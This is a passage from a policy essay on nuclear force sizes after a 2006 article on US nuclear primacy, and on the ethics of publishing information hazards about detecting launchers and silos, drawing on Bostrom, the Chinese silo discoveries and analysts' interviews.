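Comparing the size of the two forces before and after is a rough test. The earlier figures come from the 2006 dispute and its press coverage, and most of the later ones are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| | 2006 | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian strategic warheads | about 3,800 | within a limit of 1,550 deployed (2023) |
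| Russian land-based intercontinental missiles | 550 to 590 | 324 |
| Russian missile submarines | 9 | 13 |
| Chinese nuclear weapons | 80 to 130 | about 600 |
| Chinese missiles in silos or other fixed positions | 18 intercontinental | 343 launchers in silos |
| Chinese missile submarines | none in working order | 6 |

Russia did not start a numerical arms race. Lieber and Press (2023) noted in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* that Russia still appeared to be within the limits of New START. The treaty counts each bomber as one warhead however many it carries, but this undercounts Russia's warheads by far too little to hide a build-up. Russia's land-based force has stayed well above the 150 missiles that some experts had predicted for 2010, which could be due to the 2006 article, oil money or plans that Russia already had.

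These figures are consistent with the view that the article changed nothing. Blair and Chen supported that view with a longer record. They argued that Russia's forces had become acutely vulnerable in about 1991, when Russia cut back its patrols, and that this had led to no arms race or nuclear crisis in 15 years. Their argument is good evidence that weakness alone does not force a country to rearm, but it is less useful for predicting what Russia would do in 2006, when it had more money and trusted Washington less. It also suggests that publication had an effect of its own, since Russian forces were hardly weaker in March 2006 than a year earlier, but ministers were now defending them in the newspapers.

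Lieber and Press blurred this distinction in their reply in *International Security*. They cited angry statements by Putin, his defence minister and Gaidar as evidence that Russia was reacting to better American weapons, although Gaidar had been reacting to their earlier article.

There is little sign that the article corrected American policy. The United States later deployed the new W76 fuse and put MX warheads on Minuteman missiles, and it had no plans for satellite guidance even in 2006. Lieber and Press did get a debate, both in the two journals and in the Moscow Times. There, in *We Can't Stay MAD Forever*, the retired American general Kevin Ryan wrote that the United States should make clear it would never use nuclear weapons first, a policy it has not adopted.

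China was already modernising its nuclear forces in 2006, so the hundreds of silos it built many years later do not clearly confirm Press's prediction. A Pentagon report from May 2006 described Beijing as introducing more capable and survivable nuclear systems in greater numbers (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2021). The *People's Daily* had dismissed absolute nuclear hegemony as a fantasy that March. Blair and Chen argued that Chinese strategists were indifferent to nuclear primacy and worried more about precise conventional weapons and missile defence, since an American president might use those more readily.

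They may have overstated the indifference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Investigation of China* (2009) summarises an article by Li Bin and Nie Hongyi, who worried that the United States had moved submarine warheads to the Pacific, where shorter flight times would give China's mobile missiles less time to escape. They still thought that fairly cheap countermeasures would preserve China's ability to retaliate. They were concerned about the deployment itself, which China could observe without the *Foreign Affairs* article. The silos came some 14 years after that article and have several better explanations, so Press may have been right about what China would do even if his article played no part in it.

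The evidence is therefore good enough to reject the explanations that Moscow learned of a military weakness from the article and that Washington changed its weapons because of it. It cannot distinguish between the other two explanations. If Arbatov's argument led Russia to spend a little more on missiles it already meant to build, the arsenal totals would look much the same as if nobody had listened to him. Only Russian budget papers from that summer could settle the matter. The size of an arsenal also cannot show whether the article made leaders in Moscow or Beijing quicker to put their forces on alert in a crisis, which was one of the dangers Press had warned about.

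## Information hazards: what to publish and what to withhold

Lieber and Press thought a public debate about nuclear weapons was worth the alarm their article might cause. Anyone who writes about AI and hidden weapons faces a similar decision, but besides publishing in full or staying silent, they can cut a passage, show a draft to someone first, or wait until the owner of the weapons has fixed the weakness. How careful an author should be depends on who could use the text, whether those people already know what it contains, and how fast the threatened side could protect itself.

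### Harm from true information

An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues more than thirty types. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader could work out, such as splitting atoms to power a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and public discussion of what a country fears most shortens the search for an effective one.

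In a submarine hunt, the settings of a trained detection algorithm would be data, and the suggestion that some neglected signal might reveal a submarine would be an idea. If that suggestion had gone unread in an engineering journal for years, a newspaper article about it could create an attention hazard by persuading a defence minister to fund the research.

Some of Bostrom's other categories concern how a text affects readers' beliefs and feelings. A signaling hazard arises when speaking reveals something about the speaker. Gaidar's complaint that the 2006 article looked official is close to this. An evocation hazard arises when a vivid description stirs people in a way dry prose would not. Bostrom also notes that some nuclear threats work because nobody knows how leaders would behave in a crisis, so information that removed this uncertainty could weaken them.

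False claims fall outside the definition of an information hazard, and many of the alarming claims about AI and submarines are false or exaggerated. The supposed missile gap was not an information hazard, because the gap did not exist. False claims need different treatment from true ones. More publication usually helps with a false claim, which does less harm once somebody refutes it, but it doesn't make a working detection method any less useful to an attacker.

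An author often can't tell which problem a draft presents. If he withholds a frightening result that he wrongly believes, he also keeps it from the critics who would have found the mistake. Refuting a false claim can be risky too, since an engineer who explains why a proposed sensor fails may have to describe what would make it work.

### From general judgements to exact locations

The table grades publications by how much they could help an attacker, from least to most.

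| Publication | Who gains | Would a capable state know anyway? | How fast could the defender respond? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General judgement that forces are safe or at risk | Voters, legislators and officials without secret information | Yes | It has nothing specific to fix |
| Model with public inputs | Outside critics and smaller governments | Yes, with better inputs | Years, if it needs new forces |
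| Survey of countermeasures | Mainly the defender | Mostly | Weeks for netting, longer for good decoys |
| Detailed detection method | Any state with suitable sensors, and a defender who reads it in time | Not always | Weeks to more than a decade |
| Locations of particular weapons | A state ready to attack | Usually for silos, not always for launchers | Minutes for a truck, never for a silo |

A major power learns little from a model built on public inputs. Lieber and Press had to rely on public estimates of American missile accuracy, while the Pentagon had the test results. Any government that could afford radar satellites could have done MacDonald's calculations about them itself.

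An attacker who reads a survey of countermeasures may train its algorithms to recognise dummy launchers. It learns little from general advice to build dummies, but exact instructions for making one that fools a particular radar are much more sensitive, because an attacker could use them to tell the dummies from the real launchers.

The most important consideration in publishing a detection method is how quickly the defender can counter it. Suppose an algorithm recognises launchers by the way crews park their support vehicles. The army can change its parking habits within a week, so publishing the method mainly warns it to do so. If the algorithm detects a sound made by a submarine's hull, the navy may need a new class of submarine. A method the United States has used for years might also be new to India or Pakistan, which each have mobile launchers within easy range of the other.

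Old photographs are no use for aiming at a launcher, but a year of them may still show which tunnels its crew prefers.

The publications that help an attacker most are not necessarily the ones that cause the most fear. A general judgement can alarm a whole country without helping an attacker, while a specialist paper on sonar may alarm almost nobody. The 2006 article used a model with public inputs, which would help an attacker little, but it still upset officials in Moscow. Authors who make general judgements should worry mainly about exaggerating and seeming to speak for a government, and those who write about methods should worry about which details they publish.

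### The silos in the desert

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a young researcher working with the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in north-western China. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) explains that the builders had put a distinctive shelter over each site. The two men knew to look for these shelters because the same kind stood at a Chinese missile training area, where parts of a silo lay in the open. Because the field covered about 700 square miles and a single high-resolution satellite picture covers only 30, they searched coarser images from the company Planet, which photographed the area almost daily. Those images showed details of about 3 metres.

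A month later, the Federation of American Scientists announced another 110 silos near Hami, and in August a US Air Force research institute publicised what looked like a third field (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*). The Federation's *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were for missiles.

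Outsiders had published the exact positions of more than 200 launch sites, which is among the more dangerous kinds of information in the table, but this gave the United States almost no military help. Lewis and Eveleth themselves wrote that silos are extremely easy to identify from space. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* argues that the American military command responsible for nuclear weapons probably knew about the sites long before. The command may have kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher line on China.

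U.S. Strategic Command welcomed the news about China's missile silos once it was public. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos* (2021) quotes the command's message: "The public has discovered what we have been saying all along." The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese Missile Silos* reports that the command's head then urged outsiders to continue the search. He probably would not have done so if he thought they were revealing anything his own forces needed to keep secret.

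The case suggests that the table's last row should be split, because the positions of silos are close to harmless between major powers and the positions of launchers are not. Lewis suspected that China would move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker couldn't tell which were full. If he was right, revealing which silos held missiles could have been more dangerous than revealing the positions of silos or launchers, and an analyst might have identified the full silos from similar pictures by watching where the loading crews went.

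Lewis and Eveleth's description of the shelters also showed China how outsiders had recognised its silos, which could help it disguise the next ones. The Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022), a study of how analysts and journalists decide what to publish, calls such telltale features "signatures" and notes that intelligence agencies guard them closely. Helping a government hide sanctions violations is harmful, but helping it hide weapons meant for retaliation may make a first strike less tempting.

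The main risk from the silo discoveries was political. Bugos and Masterson reported that Republicans in Congress cited the discoveries as a reason to modernise American nuclear weapons faster. Outside findings can also enter official estimates. The Pentagon's 2020 report to Congress credited an analyst's earlier discovery of silos at a Chinese missile training area, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. A table that grades information by how much it would help an attacker can't predict effects like these.

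### Telling Moscow about locks

In the early 1960s American officials worried that someone might seize or fire one of the nuclear weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe without the president's permission. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for them, called permissive action links, which prevent a weapon from detonating until somebody enters the right code. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks at a public conference in Michigan. American officials were content for the Soviet Union to learn about them, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

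McNaughton's speech belongs with the surveys of countermeasures, though the danger it addressed was an unauthorised launch rather than a disarming strike. Soviet engineers could surely have invented a lock themselves, so he mostly gave them the idea and the news that Americans thought it worth the trouble. Knowing that the lock existed would not help a thief open it, but the wiring and the codes might have helped him get around it, and the Americans kept those secret.

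The Soviet Union later put locks on weapons of its own, but it may have done so without any American prompting, since its leaders had long insisted on tight control of their generals. The speech is therefore better evidence that a government can share a safety idea without giving up much than that a rival will adopt the idea as a result. It was also an official disclosure rather than public analysis.

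### What analysts do now

For *Feeling the Burden*, the Stanley Center, an American foundation, interviewed 20 analysts and 8 journalists in the summer of 2020. The analysts used satellite pictures and other public data to study nuclear programmes and security. They overwhelmingly said they followed no ethical framework. Most had colleagues check their work before publication, but mainly for accuracy and legal risk, and rarely to decide whether to publish it. Some answered questions about ethics by describing how careful they were with facts. *Feeling the Burden* warns that accuracy and ethics are separate questions, because an accurate report can still do harm.

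Everyone interviewed described an uncomfortable decision. The Stanley Center altered some of the stories to protect people's identities, so they are better evidence of the kinds of choices analysts face than of particular events. One analyst, tracking a terrorist group in Africa, came across an American and allied military operation and agreed to an official request not to publish. Another found what seemed to be an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear programme. Officials wanted him to wait, but he published anyway, and inspectors eventually got access to the site.

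After Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in January 2020, the American government played down the danger to its troops. An analyst saw from satellite pictures that the missiles had hit their targets. He hesitated to post this because contradicting the official account might have pushed the president to retaliate. Another analyst worried that describing a flaw in a North Korean missile could inadvertently tell its engineers how to fix it.

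Some organisations have since tried to be more systematic. The Open Nuclear Network planned to have colleagues challenge each analysis and to consult trusted outsiders before publishing, according to the Stanley Center's *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (2020). The Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* describes a week-long course in July 2025 for more than two dozen new analysts, which included material on ethics.

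Writers who came to nuclear weapons from the study of extreme risks have been more explicit about information hazards. In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, a long blog post connected with the research group Rethink Priorities, Aird and Aldred listed better detection of launchers among the developments that most concerned them. They cut some passages and left out some technologies. They asked reviewers how hazardous the draft was, directing certain people to specific sections, and offered the unpublished notes to readers who thought they would be useful.

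Aird and Aldred's approach takes little effort and lets readers know that something is missing. But readers cannot check whether the cuts were justified, and Aird and Aldred did not say how they would decide who gets the notes. Announcing a cut can also attract curiosity. Bostrom warns that visible efforts to hide an idea can suggest to an enemy that it is worth having.

Lalwani's advice in the 80,000 Hours interview is more about tone than secrecy. She wants governments to carefully calibrate any statements about racing to advanced AI or being first to develop a "wonder weapon", because such talk could worsen a costly and risky nuclear competition. Executives of AI companies could follow the same advice without withholding technical facts. Honest authors would lose almost nothing by following it, since a well-calibrated claim is also more accurate.

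### When any one of ten can publish

Even when every author is careful, dangerous information can be likely to get out, because only one of them has to publish it. Suppose ten well-meaning analysts have each found the same dangerous method of locating launchers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65 per cent. With thirty analysts, that chance rises to 96 per cent.

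Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, named this problem and gave the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each person's chance of error and N is the number of people. They compare it to an auction, in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value. One of their examples is *The Progressive*, an American magazine that pieced together the workings of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. Its staff thought undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

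The figure of 65 per cent assumes that the ten make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same textbook, they may be right or wrong together, and the risk is closer to 10 per cent. The curse also matters much less for general judgements than for working methods, which can't be withdrawn once one person publishes them. One more article saying that submarines are in danger changes little.

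Consultation makes mistaken publication much less likely. If the ten analysts work in five pairs, and nobody publishes without a partner's agreement, the chance falls from 65 to 5 per cent. If six of the ten must vote to publish, it falls to about one in 7,000. When analysts can't consult, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should demand stronger reasons before acting. In their example, someone who knows that three others could also act should go ahead only if the benefit looks larger than the typical error in such a judgement.

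The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a useful paper needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it.

National rules don't solve the problem either. If the United States forbids a publication and another country allows it, the more permissive country decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the 2016 version of the paper, makes this point about international cases generally. It also admits that the historical record may favour acting alone, and gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them would presumably have refused. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that admission.

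### The case for publishing

A larger group is more likely to include someone who publishes a dangerous method, but it is also more likely to include someone who catches a mistake, which is a reason to publish analysis openly. Suppose an influential paper wrongly claims that AI can find submarines, and each expert who reads it has an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting the error. The chance that at least one notices is 66 per cent if three experts in a secret office read it, and 97 per cent if ten outsiders do.

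Publishing an analysis lets other experts check it and correct errors. This happened to some extent in the 2006 dispute, when Podvig checked the missile paths that Lieber and Press had posted. Lewis and Eveleth corrected their own account of when construction at Yumen had begun after checking older pictures. But experts can correct only what they can see, as the missile gap scare showed.

Citizens also have a claim to this information. They pay for the submarines and would die if deterrence failed, and they can't judge a request for new weapons if only the people requesting them may discuss the threat. *Feeling the Burden* quotes Jeffrey Lewis as saying that people once had to believe what the government told them, and that this is "how we got the Iraq War."

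The only agency assessing a threat may also stand to gain from it, as the American air force did when it overestimated Soviet missiles before 1960. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders get their power mainly from access to secrets, so it isn't surprising that they think publication is dangerous. Bostrom takes neither side. He says the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because societies may invest too little in information even after accounting for the harm it can do.

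These arguments are strong for publishing general judgements, models and broad surveys of countermeasures, but much weaker for publishing detection methods and launcher positions. For example, a voter can decide whether to pay for quieter submarines without knowing which sound makes the current ones detectable.

### Between publishing and silence

Review before publication is the easiest compromise to adopt. In the early 2000s, two studies were published that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice, though the agreement had no legal force. A similar arrangement for AI and nuclear weapons would need reviewers who know both fields, and few people do. Lewis is one, since he belongs to a group at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models.

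Asking officials to review a draft is more awkward. They know which details are sensitive but often can't say why, and they may object to a paper only because it embarrasses them. Their answer can also reveal sensitive information. When officials asked the analyst who was tracking Iran to wait, he guessed from the request that negotiations were under way.

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing. The same practice works well when an American finds a weakness in American submarines, much as Wohlstetter first reported the bombers' weakness in secret.

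Private disclosure fails when an American analyst finds a way to locate Chinese launchers. Telling only Washington gives the method to the possible attacker and leaves China unaware, while telling Beijing privately could be a crime. Publishing informs both governments, and if the fix is quick, China can protect its launchers before a crisis. If the fix would take ten years, staying silent may be the least bad choice, though the analyst can't know whether American intelligence has already found the same weakness.

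Conversations between experts from rival countries, such as the Pugwash meetings, let each side ask what the other meant. Lalwani recommends keeping such channels open, and Lewis sits on an American scientific committee that holds talks with Chinese, Russian and Indian counterparts. A history of exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear scientists from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) argues that cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear power. It rejects the popular American view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly by stealing secrets. Suspicion of theft is one reason such exchanges are hard to sustain. The exchanges also exclude the public, and a Chinese scientist may not be free to depart from the official position.

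An author can also publish a remedy with the threat, preferably one that, unlike the MX missile, doesn't endanger the rival's weapons. A paper might explain that satellites are getting better at recognising launchers, and that netting and dummies are cheap countermeasures. It could leave out the exact features the software uses to identify launchers and the materials that would hide them. An army that owns launchers has engineers who can test these details privately against its own satellites.
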